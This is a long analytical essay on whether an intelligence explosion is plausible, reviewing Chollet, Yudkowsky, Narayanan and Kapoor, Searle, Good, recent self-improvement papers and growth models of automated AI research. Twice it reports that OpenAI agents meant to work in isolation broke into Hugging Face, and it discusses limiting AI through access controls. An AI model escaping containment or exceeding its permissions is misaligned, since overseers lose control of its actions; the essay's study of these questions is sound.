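François Chollet, who created the widely used neural network library Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. He argues that a mind can do only what its body, tools and surroundings allow. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and a clever person raised alone in the jungle would not learn to read or do science. Chollet also observes that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional power or solve major unsolved problems. He concludes that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do, and would also limit a machine with a superhuman brain.

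Chollet argues that no person could build such a machine alone. Billions of people have spent thousands of years accumulating the necessary books, mathematics and computers, so in his view civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI. He thinks a single one of these AIs, like a single person, could not create something greater than itself. The AIs would contribute to civilization, which would keep improving AI as it does now.

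Chollet adds that self-improvement is common and doesn't usually cause an explosion. Better manufacturing robots help to make better manufacturing robots, and investors reinvest their profits. His main example is science, where each discovery helps with later ones, yet physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and specialize more narrowly. In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that self-improving systems are real and that people can speed up problem-solving, but argues that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

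### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Chollet nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He set out to show that Chollet's arguments fail, not to prove that an explosion will happen.

Chollet had denied that there is any such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one. He used coins to explain what a general method is. Someone who always gives heads a 73 per cent chance does well with only one kind of coin. A rule named after the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of heads as

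(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of about two thirds for heads. It can estimate the bias of any coin, so it is more general. A person is more general still, and can notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, while the rule only estimates that a third of the flips are heads. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also criticized Chollet's use of the theorem, but found some valuable points elsewhere in the essay.

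Yudkowsky's answer to the point about high IQs is also convincing. Einstein's brain had the same basic design as everyone else's and was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. We can't infer the limits of machines from the small differences between people, just as we couldn't have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee that nobody would ever walk on the Moon.

He answered the argument about civilization with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself. It surpassed everything that generations of players had learned, which refutes the idea that a single system can never outdo our accumulated knowledge. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games quickly. Proving theorems with an automatic checker is somewhat similar, while much of science has to wait for experiments.

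Chollet's argument has another weakness. Chan and colleagues describe an explosion caused by millions of AI copies working together with the tools and knowledge that people have already accumulated. That is much closer to what Chollet calls a civilization than to a single isolated mind.

His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Yudkowsky imagined speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold while leaving them with ordinary computers, and guessed, without data, that progress might become 50 times faster. Even that speedup would fit 50 years of progress into one, so the bottlenecks would have to cancel nearly all the gain to prevent an explosion.

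He broadly agreed that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, but he blamed human bureaucracies for this and did not expect a single unified system to have the same trouble. The reply gives little evidence for this view. He also noted that the world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes Chollet's claim that no complex system in the real world grows this way. But an economy that grows by a few per cent a year is not exploding, so the example does little to support Good's argument.

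### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor focus less on how capable machines become than on what happens next. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes them as a professor and a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton who compare AI to electricity, the car and the internet. They published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025 and clarified it that September in their newsletter of the same name.

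In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, Narayanan separates four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model. A company turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users try it, perhaps by making simple apps. Finally, people and organizations adapt to it. According to the newsletter, each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model does not remove the limits on later stages. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it.

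Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they found it strange that more people took an interest in their view after being disappointed by GPT-5 in 2025. The best test of their view is therefore how quickly work and institutions change, which benchmark scores do little to measure.

They also distinguish a system's capability from its power over events. A system can act only through the access and permissions it has, and people can limit these from outside. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling AI in this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard". However, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation broke into Hugging Face, which is evidence against this because OpenAI had every reason to contain them.

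Physical experiments could limit a system's power too. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for discoveries. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long. The simulation assumed that intelligence cannot shorten a test, so it illustrates this limit but isn't independent evidence for it.

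If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there will be no singularity of the kind Ulam described, a sudden break in human affairs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) likewise notes that an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies must reorganize their work, governments must develop expertise and workers must decide when to trust the systems.

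An intelligence explosion inside a laboratory remains possible, because an AI company can use a better system for its own research without waiting for customers or new laws. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building powerful systems. To support this, they need evidence of obstacles to research itself, such as shortages of computing power, rather than examples like the slow modernization of air traffic control.

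They also say that AI's effects on society are hard to predict even three to five years ahead, and they don't claim to know what will follow the world they describe. They compare trying to find out now to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

The blog post *ai is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not normal. This is a fair warning against assuming that the early pace will continue indefinitely. But Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

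### What 25 researchers thought

AI researchers are divided too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. The interviewers had invited 182. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

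Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only one or two (the paper gives both figures) rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth because of technical constraints. At least 11 must therefore have had such doubts and still considered automated AI research a serious risk. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected machines to find the ideas harder.

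Most researchers at the companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail and their employers encouraged them to discuss the subject. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the idea could make you look like a crackpot. Both groups have reasons to be biased, since companies depend on investors and attract people who already believe in rapid progress, while academics may worry about their reputations and funding.

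Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI systems capable of this research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If most companies did keep the systems private, research could speed up long before the public had anything to adapt to.

These counts are not a reliable measure of opinion in the field, because the sample was small and not random, and the people who accepted the invitation may have been unusually interested in the subject. Only seven participants were company researchers, so one of them changing their mind would move that group's result by 14 percentage points. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted participants' views into the categories used to compare the groups, so both steps could contain unnoticed errors. Participants also heard an intelligence explosion defined as exponential growth that eventually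 needs no people, without Thorstad's condition that it continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than us.

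## Does the explosion argument need machines that really think?

Thorstad, Chollet, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an explosion will happen, but their main reasons don't depend on whether machines really think. John Searle made the more basic objection that computers have no intelligence. Whether his objection works depends on whether "thinking" in the explosion argument means performance, the right kind of process, or understanding.

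### The argument step by step

The table takes the steps of the argument in order and gives the least that each one requires.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| People build a machine that is better than anyone at designing machines | Performance |
| It designs a better machine | Performance |
| Someone builds the new machine and sets it to work | A decision, which people can make |
| The improvements don't become too small or too slow | Performance on harder and harder problems, which may take a particular kind of process |
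| Machine intelligence rises far beyond ours | Performance, if "intelligence" means ability |

No step of the explosion argument requires a machine to understand or experience anything. The argument is no weaker if we replace "intelligence" with "skill at designing machines" throughout. This also avoids a problem with Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which covers every intellectual activity. If one of those activities is writing a sonnet out of felt emotion, as Geoffrey Jefferson demanded, a machine without feelings could never qualify, however well it designed computers.

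If a machine "thinks" whenever it does what a thinking person does, the explosion argument supports only a conclusion about performance. Suppose someone argues that machines that think in this sense will design better ones, and that the world will therefore contain minds far greater than ours. The word "minds" suggests understanding and experience, which premises about performance don't establish. Vinge's talk of computers that are "awake" makes this mistake easy.

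### Searle and Floridi

In October 2014 Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in "What Your Computer Can't Know". He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). He concluded that there was no real danger of their rising up and killing us on their own. He did accept that people could misuse computers, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactors (Levine, *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*).

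The Chinese room was meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. In the review, Searle distinguished things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, from things that exist only because people treat them a certain way, such as money. He put human consciousness in the first group and computation in the second. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* gives the example of a computer that adds 2 and 2. Searle held that its output means nothing until a person interprets it, and that apart from us there are only electrical changes in a circuit.

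Even if he is right, the electrical changes in a computer have effects whether or not anyone interprets them. If a program sends its output to an automated factory, the factory might make a faster chip than the one the program ran on. One could argue that computers never design anything and people only design things with their help, so there is no machine designer to begin Good's series, but if the new chip is faster, the next program will still run faster on it.

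Searle's conclusion about danger has a similar weakness. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his claim that we need not fear computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". Perhaps no computer intends anything, but it can still cause harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and nobody had settled whether they had intentions. Searle based a prediction about behavior on a claim about understanding, so he needed a further argument that behavior of this kind requires understanding.

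In 2016 he told the Norwegian paper Ny Tid that he had lectured to people at Google and said they were talking nonsense. He was objecting to the idea that machines will become conscious if they run fast enough, and the explosion argument doesn't depend on that idea.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford, also rejected superintelligence, though he called Searle's article, which had reviewed one of his books as well, "astonishingly shallow and misguided". In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, "Should We Be Afraid of AI?", Floridi argued that true AI is logically possible but utterly implausible. He thought nobody knew how to begin building it, and that reasoning about what would follow if it appeared was no evidence of whether it would.

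Floridi explained the success of existing machines without crediting them with intelligence. A dishwasher works because engineers built a box in which a simple mechanism can clean dishes without washing them as a person does. He thought people were similarly adapting more and more of the world to suit unintelligent machines.

This explanation has held up better than his forecast. The proof checker Lean is an environment of this kind, because it lets a machine make many mistakes and still succeed at mathematics. But much of AI research also takes place in files and automatic tests. If companies can adapt the rest of it to machines too, the machines could improve their successors without being intelligent in Floridi's sense. To rule out an explosion, he would have to identify a part of the research that nobody can adapt.

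### Whether submarines swim

Chalmers answered this kind of objection in his 2010 paper. He accepted that people disagree about whether a machine could be conscious or truly intelligent, but said that a system with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world either way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose you work out that a program, when run, will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity. If someone then tells you that running it also produces consciousness, you have no reason to change your prediction.

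The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1984 that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. Whether a submarine swims depends on how we use the English word, and the submarine crosses the ocean either way.

This works well as a reply to Searle, but it assumes that the machine can perform as claimed. To predict how fast a submarine could go, we need to know how it is propelled, even if we never decide whether it swims. Similarly, a machine may need some particular inner capacity to become good at design or to keep improving. Such a capacity would belong to thinking as process, and would matter to the explosion argument even if experience did not.

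### Good's economy of meaning

Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would need to handle meanings, because meaning saves memory. He noted that people can often recall the point of something they read long ago, but rarely its exact words.

Good compared this to cleaning up a noisy signal. People pronounce a word slightly differently every time, but a listener who recognizes the word can forget the exact sound and remember only the word. He thought something similar happens at every level of language, and that grasping the meaning of a statement is the last stage. He estimated the saving as follows:

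1. Suppose there are 100 ways to state each fact. Good called this number a pure guess.
2. A machine that stores every wording separately needs 100 records for each fact, while one that stores meanings needs a single record.
3. The machine must also connect facts, such as that it is raining and that the roads are slippery. Any of the 100 wordings of one may go with any of the 100 wordings of the other, so a machine that stores wordings needs 10,000 links for each connection.
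4. With N connected pairs of facts, it needs 10,000N links instead of N. For a million pairs, that is ten billion links instead of a million.

The links matter because recalling one fact usually requires having several others in mind.

Good also tried to describe what a stored meaning physically is. Following the psychologist Donald Hebb, he supposed that a thought corresponds to a group of neurons that fire together, which he called an assembly. The meaning of a statement s, for a particular brain or machine in a particular state, is its effect on which assembly fires next. For each assembly A he suggested measuring this effect by

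log [P(A after being told that s is true) / P(A after being told that s is false)]

For example, suppose a person is 20 times as likely to think of an umbrella after being told that it is raining as after being told that it is not. The value for that thought is then log 20. The values for all the assemblies together represent the meaning. Good compared "true" with "false", rather than with saying nothing, because someone who already believes that it is raining may react very little to being told so, even though the statement still has a meaning for that person.

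The economy argument gives a good reason to expect capable machines to represent different wordings in a common form. Ned Block's imaginary table of conversations has no such form, and it would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Some direct evidence came in 2025, when researchers at Anthropic reported that a Claude model used some of the same internal features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

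But saving memory is only an advantage, and a machine with enough storage might do without stored meanings for some tasks. Searle could accept the whole argument and still deny that the machine understands, because Good's stored meanings are only tendencies of one physical state to cause another. Good didn't claim otherwise. He thought people had overlooked the economy of meaning because they associate meaning with the metaphysics of consciousness, which he set aside.

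Good was less sure how a machine would acquire meanings. In 1962 he linked programming in ordinary language to nearly perfect machine translation, which he believed would require a deep analysis of meaning. By 1965 he thought a neural network might learn meanings through rewards and punishments, much as a child does, without designers solving every problem first. The later view was closer to the truth. People can now ask for a program in ordinary language, and nobody had to write down a theory of meaning first.

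### Why imitation is not improvement

Good's argument concerns what a machine needs to be competent, while two papers from 2026 cover what it needs to keep improving.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model that trains its successor on its own output. If the model assigns probabilities Q to different texts and its successor assigns R, the successor's average loss is

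entropy of Q + mismatch between Q and R

The entropy doesn't depend on the successor, and the mismatch is zero only when R equals Q, so the successor with the lowest average loss is an exact copy of the model. Suppose it rains on 80 per cent of days, but a model puts the figure at 70. A successor trained only on days the model generates has an average loss of 0.88 bits if it also predicts 70 per cent and 0.92 bits if it predicts 80, so the training penalizes the correct figure.

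With a limited number of samples, the successor may be worse than a copy. In a simple case where each generation consists of 100 random draws from the one before, diversity falls by 1 per cent a generation on average, leaving about 37 per cent after 100 generations.

Information from outside can prevent this, even if its share of each update keeps shrinking, as long as the total correction over time is large enough. If outside data make up a half, then a third, then a quarter of successive updates, and so on, the original error shrinks toward zero. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the error remains.

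These results are proofs about idealized training, and they refute the idea that a model can improve just by imitating itself. Zenil and colleagues make the larger claim that an intelligence explosion also requires "symbolic model synthesis". By this they mean building explicit models (such as programs, equations or causal models), working out what they imply, and testing the results against something independent.

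To test part of this, they had programs try to discover 48 hidden rules that each generated a sequence of zeros and ones. Each program started with eight digits and had 14 rounds to learn more. The table shows how well each program then predicted the next 64 digits.

| Source of new digits | Correct predictions | Rules found exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own current guess at the rule | 54% | 2% |
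| The true sequence, at random positions | 99% | 88% |
| The true sequence, where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

In all three conditions, the program's guesses fitted every digit it had accepted, so fitting its own evidence did not show that it was making progress. However, a program that receives no new information can hardly be expected to identify the rule. The program also searched among explicit rules in every condition, including the one where it failed. The experiment therefore supports the need for outside tests, but not the separate claim that the system needs explicit models.

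In another of their experiments, more directly relevant to explicit models, a small neural network was given 16 digits of a sequence and predicted later digits with 54 per cent accuracy. Averaging over all the candidate rules that fitted those digits gave 75 per cent. But the candidates always included the correct rule, and the network had only those 16 digits to learn from. The result is therefore better evidence that a good list of hypotheses helps than that neural networks are limited.

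The requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because Zenil and colleagues define "symbolic" by what a system does. A neural network that writes programs and learns from running them would qualify. They say recent systems such as Fable and Astra already include some model synthesis, but the 26 language models they measured included none of these systems.

They say that a system would count against their thesis if it only imitated its own output, without building explicit models or using independent tests, and still kept making discoveries that outsiders could verify in changing fields. That is a fair test, but few people expect such a system to exist. It would be more informative to compare two systems that use the same outside tests, where only one builds explicit models. If both kept improving equally well, the improvement would be due to the outside tests rather than the explicit models.

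### A machine that contains its own description

Zhang and colleagues propose a different requirement, based on von Neumann's work on machines that reproduce. Von Neumann noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complicated as they are and can evolve into more complicated ones. He suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity would build simpler machines, but that machines above it could build more complex ones, and the process could become "explosive".

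His self-reproducing machine has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes, and a controller. It carries a tape describing all three parts and works like this:

1. The copier duplicates the tape.
2. The constructor reads one copy and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the other copy of the tape to the new machine.

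The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would need to include another description, and so on without end. If a change to the tape adds a useful part, later generations inherit it.

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to programs that improve themselves. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can obtain its own complete code and compute with it. They use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version.

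They prove that a finite series of changes can turn such a program into any other program. They also prove that a self-contained program able to deliberately change every part of itself must include a description of itself and a way to interpret that description. These theorems establish which changes are possible, but they don't show that the changes will be improvements. The paper also proves that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement.

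The threshold is a conjecture, informally stated as the claim that AI systems will keep improving above a critical level of self-modeling and will stall or get worse below it. Zhang and colleagues argue that current language models are probably below it. Models can assess their own abilities to some extent, but there is no good evidence that they can inspect and change all their own workings. Systems that revise their own answers often stop improving after a few rounds.

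That evidence fits Zenil and colleagues' explanation just as well, because a system may stall because it lacks outside tests rather than self-knowledge. The assumption that the system is self-contained is also a problem. Good's machine only has to design another machine, which requires a blueprint of that other machine. A language model could rewrite a company's training code and start training a successor without containing a description of itself.

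Zhang and colleagues can reply that the whole system of models, code and computers is then what improves itself, and that it must contain its own description. But the company already keeps its code and its models' parameters in files. If those files count as the description, the threshold may not be much of an obstacle.

It would count against the informal conjecture if a series of AI systems kept improving without human help, even though neither the systems nor the files they used contained a full description of them. It would also count against it if a system with complete access to its own workings stalled despite good tests and enough computing power. But since nobody can measure self-modeling, a defender could always say that the improving systems were above the threshold or that the stalled one was below it. The formal version is even harder to test, because it claims only that self-description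 is necessary within the mathematical model.

### What consciousness would change

Neither paper's argument requires a machine to be conscious. Zhang and colleagues use "introspection" to mean a program's ability to simulate its own operation, whether or not it experiences anything.

Consciousness would matter a great deal morally. Good asked in 1965 whether a machine could feel pain, especially if its artificial neurons were chemical, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete. These questions are more serious if there are many such machines. The low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate is 2 million automated researchers in one company. If each could suffer, decisions about copying, changing and deleting them would affect as many beings as live in a large city. If machines eventually replaced people, it would also matter whether they experienced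 anything.

Consciousness does not obviously affect how fast machines improve. If two machines produce the same designs at the same speed, they will have the same successors, even if only one of them is conscious. Consciousness might still help a machine design well. Global workspace theory, for example, links it to making information available to many processes at once, and a machine that could not do this might be a worse designer. But we could observe that difference in the machine's work without knowing whether it was conscious.

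If people came to believe that AI systems were conscious, they might also restrict companies from copying, altering or deleting them. Those restrictions would slow the cycle of improvement whether or not the belief was true.

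## Does each improvement make the next one easier?

Each improvement to an AI system can make the next one easier by giving developers a better tool or a larger workforce, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, which makes the next one harder to find. An intelligence explosion can happen only if the first effect outweighs the second for many rounds of improvement. People have written equations for this since the 1980s, and more recently they have tried to measure which effect is stronger.

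### Solomonoff's infinity point

The speed explosion that Chalmers described, with infinitely many doublings of computer speed in four years, is a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff. The original, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is slower and includes people and money. It uses two quantities. One is the size of the computer science community, c, counting people and machines together, which starts at 1. The other is the computing power that a dollar buys, x, which also starts at 1. They change as follows:

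growth of c per year = R × x

percentage growth of x per year = a × c

R is the money spent on machines each year. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff chose the constant a so that the human community alone would double x every four years.

For any R above zero, c becomes infinite on a definite date. It takes under five years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and just over 21 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff supposed that machines equal to the human community would cost $100 million and that $10 million would be spent on them each year, so he arrived at 11 years. He admitted that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

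He also warned that when infinities like this appear in science, the equations have usually stopped being valid. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, which had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. The model also assumes that ideas never get harder to find, so a community of a given size always improves computing by the same percentage each year.

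### Moravec's weaker assumptions

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Hans Moravec (1999) wanted to see how much he could weaken such assumptions before the singularity disappeared. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. For example, a better sorting method, a simpler processor design and a better kind of circuit might each double the speed, making computers eight times as fast. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, the speed becomes infinite on a definite date. The same happens if people and computers both contribute.

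Moravec soon called this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to its effect. He tried a weaker one, in which the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so ten times the knowledge gives 100 times the total power. To his surprise, this still produced a singularity. Growth slowed to an ordinary exponential only when he assumed that total power was proportional to knowledge.

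The programmer Hal Finney doubted an assumption Moravec had kept, that knowledge would grow in proportion to computing power. In a message quoted in *Re* (Hanson, 1999), Finney argued that returns would diminish and that growing numbers of computers and people would become harder to coordinate. Economists include both effects in their equations, but Moravec's next version still did not treat them separately. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) reduced the model to one quantity that grows at a rate equal to itself raised to some power. Any power above 1 gives a singularity, though a power only slightly above 1 puts it far in the future.

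### What the exponent does

Recent work on the intelligence explosion often uses the same equation. If A is the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising, then

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the speed at the start. The exponent r measures the returns to research. When A doubles, the rate of improvement changes by a factor of 2^r, which is about 1.4 for r = 0.5, 2 for r = 1 and about 2.8 for r = 1.5.

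If r is 1, the rate doubles whenever A does, so every doubling of A takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, A still rises by more units each year, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Bostrom's assumption of falling resistance, which made the rate of improvement proportional to the square of intelligence, is the case r = 2.

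The table shows A over two years, with A = 1 at the start and k = 1.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

For r = 1.5, Moravec's solution is A = (2/(2 − t))², where t is the time in years. At 1.9 years, A is (2/0.1)² = 20² = 400. As t approaches 2, the denominator approaches zero and A grows without limit.

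After six months the highest and lowest figures differ by only 14 per cent, which a rough measure of capability could easily miss. So we can't learn much about r from the early part of a curve, and most attempts to measure it compare progress with the research that went into it instead.

In this equation, all growth faster than exponential leads to a finite-time singularity, though *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this isn't true of every equation.

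### Jones's research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research that treats Finney's two objections separately. In Toby Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The other two symbols describe the obstacles:

- λ allows for duplicated effort and is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
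- β allows for ideas getting harder to find and is above 0. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as good, the same researchers improve it by only half the percentage each year.

The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones attributed steady exponential progress to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

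AI could change this by making the number of researchers depend on A. Suppose AI systems do all the research, A is how efficiently they use computing power, and C is the amount of computing power they have. The workforce is then L = C × A. If we put this into Jones's equation and keep C fixed, the exponent on A becomes

r = 1 + λ − β

This exponent is above 1 when λ is greater than β. Progress then accelerates, because the extra researchers that an improvement makes possible speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. For example, if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 when the number of human researchers is fixed and 1.3 when machines supply the labor.

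Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, the infinite series of doublings ends after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

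### What past research suggests

To find out which case is realistic, researchers usually estimate how many times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. For steady growth in Jones's equation, this doubling ratio is λ/β. It differs from the exponent r, but the two are above 1 in exactly the same cases. If no effort is duplicated, a doubling ratio of 1.4 corresponds to r of about 1.3. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual method, which is to check whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it. If it has, the simple model predicts an explosion once AI does the research.

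In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured research productivity, defined as a field's growth rate divided by its research effort. They found that across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Their estimates imply a doubling ratio of only about a third.

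Their figures for computer chips give a very different doubling ratio, close to five. Research effort rose eighteenfold, the figure Thorstad cites, which is a little over four doublings. Transistors per chip rose a millionfold over the same period, which is about 20 doublings. Returns can therefore diminish, as Thorstad says, and still be far above the level needed for an explosion. The question for AI is whether the returns to software research are closer to those for chips or those for the whole economy.

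Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, researchers connected with Epoch AI, estimated the ratio for several kinds of software in 2024. For image recognition, they compared the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard with the number of researchers in the field. That computing power halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The table gives their central estimates, as Forethought reports them.

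| Kind of software | Software doublings per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Finding values that make a logical formula true | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under given limits | 1.1 |
| Chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but they are uncertain. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Even this range may be too narrow, because the number of researchers is a crude measure of effort. If the field grew by adding less able researchers, effort rose less than headcount, and the true ratio is higher. The estimate also concerns the compute needed to train a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one.

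Eth and Davidson give the most weight to the figure for image recognition, as the case closest to modern AI, and then adjust it by judgment. The figure leaves out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and it captures only part of the progress that lets models do new things instead of doing the same things with less computing power. They think each omission might be worth up to a factor of two, so they guess that the real ratio is between 1 and 4. They then reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 for research with a fixed amount of computing power. That range runs from half the threshold of 1 to double it, so it gives almost no reason to expect an explosion rather than a slowdown, or the reverse.

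Software could improve dramatically even if each doubling took longer than the last. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a ratio of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. With a ratio of 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned guesses like these into probabilities in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They let the doubling ratio vary between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and made similar assumptions about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that software progress after full automation would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a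 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. These figures show what the assumptions imply, but they are no better supported than the assumptions.

### Software and chips together

All these estimates cover only software, although AI might also speed up research on chips and other technologies. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a feedback loop among several kinds of research. For instance, better chips can run more AI researchers, which can improve both chips and software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single kind of research could overcome them alone.

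A simplified calculation shows why small contributions from other fields can matter:

1. Suppose software has a doubling ratio of 0.8. By itself, each doubling of the AI workforce leads to only 0.8 of another doubling, and progress slows down.
2. Suppose AI also does 5 per cent of chip research. Doubling the AI workforce then adds about 0.05 of a doubling to the total effort in chip research.
3. With a doubling ratio of 5 for chips, this produces 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 of a doubling in computing power.
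4. Together, better software and better chips enlarge the workforce by 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 doublings, which is just enough for progress to accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to trends in AI progress, assuming full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere. The model reached a singularity within six years. They also found that tasks that still require people would not prevent this if their automation advanced fast enough. Skeptics such as Chollet doubt much of what that condition assumes. The date also depends on the trends used, and in my simplified version a slightly lower ratio for software, 0.7, would turn the acceleration into a slowdown.

 

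### Whether human research is a guide to AI research

Growth in computing power, which Chan and colleagues also warned about, could have inflated the historical ratios. For example, suppose software efficiency doubled twice while the number of researchers doubled once and their computing power doubled three times. If we credit all the progress to the researchers, the ratio is 2. But if progress depends equally on researchers and computing power, the combined input doubled twice, and the ratio is 1. If computing power then stayed fixed, each doubling of the AI workforce would count as only half a doubling of the input, and the ratio would fall to 0.5.

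Growing computing power may also have kept giving researchers new ideas that were easy to find. Some algorithms work only on a large scale, so each new generation of hardware let researchers try things that had been impossible before. An AI workforce whose hardware stayed the same would not get new ideas this way.

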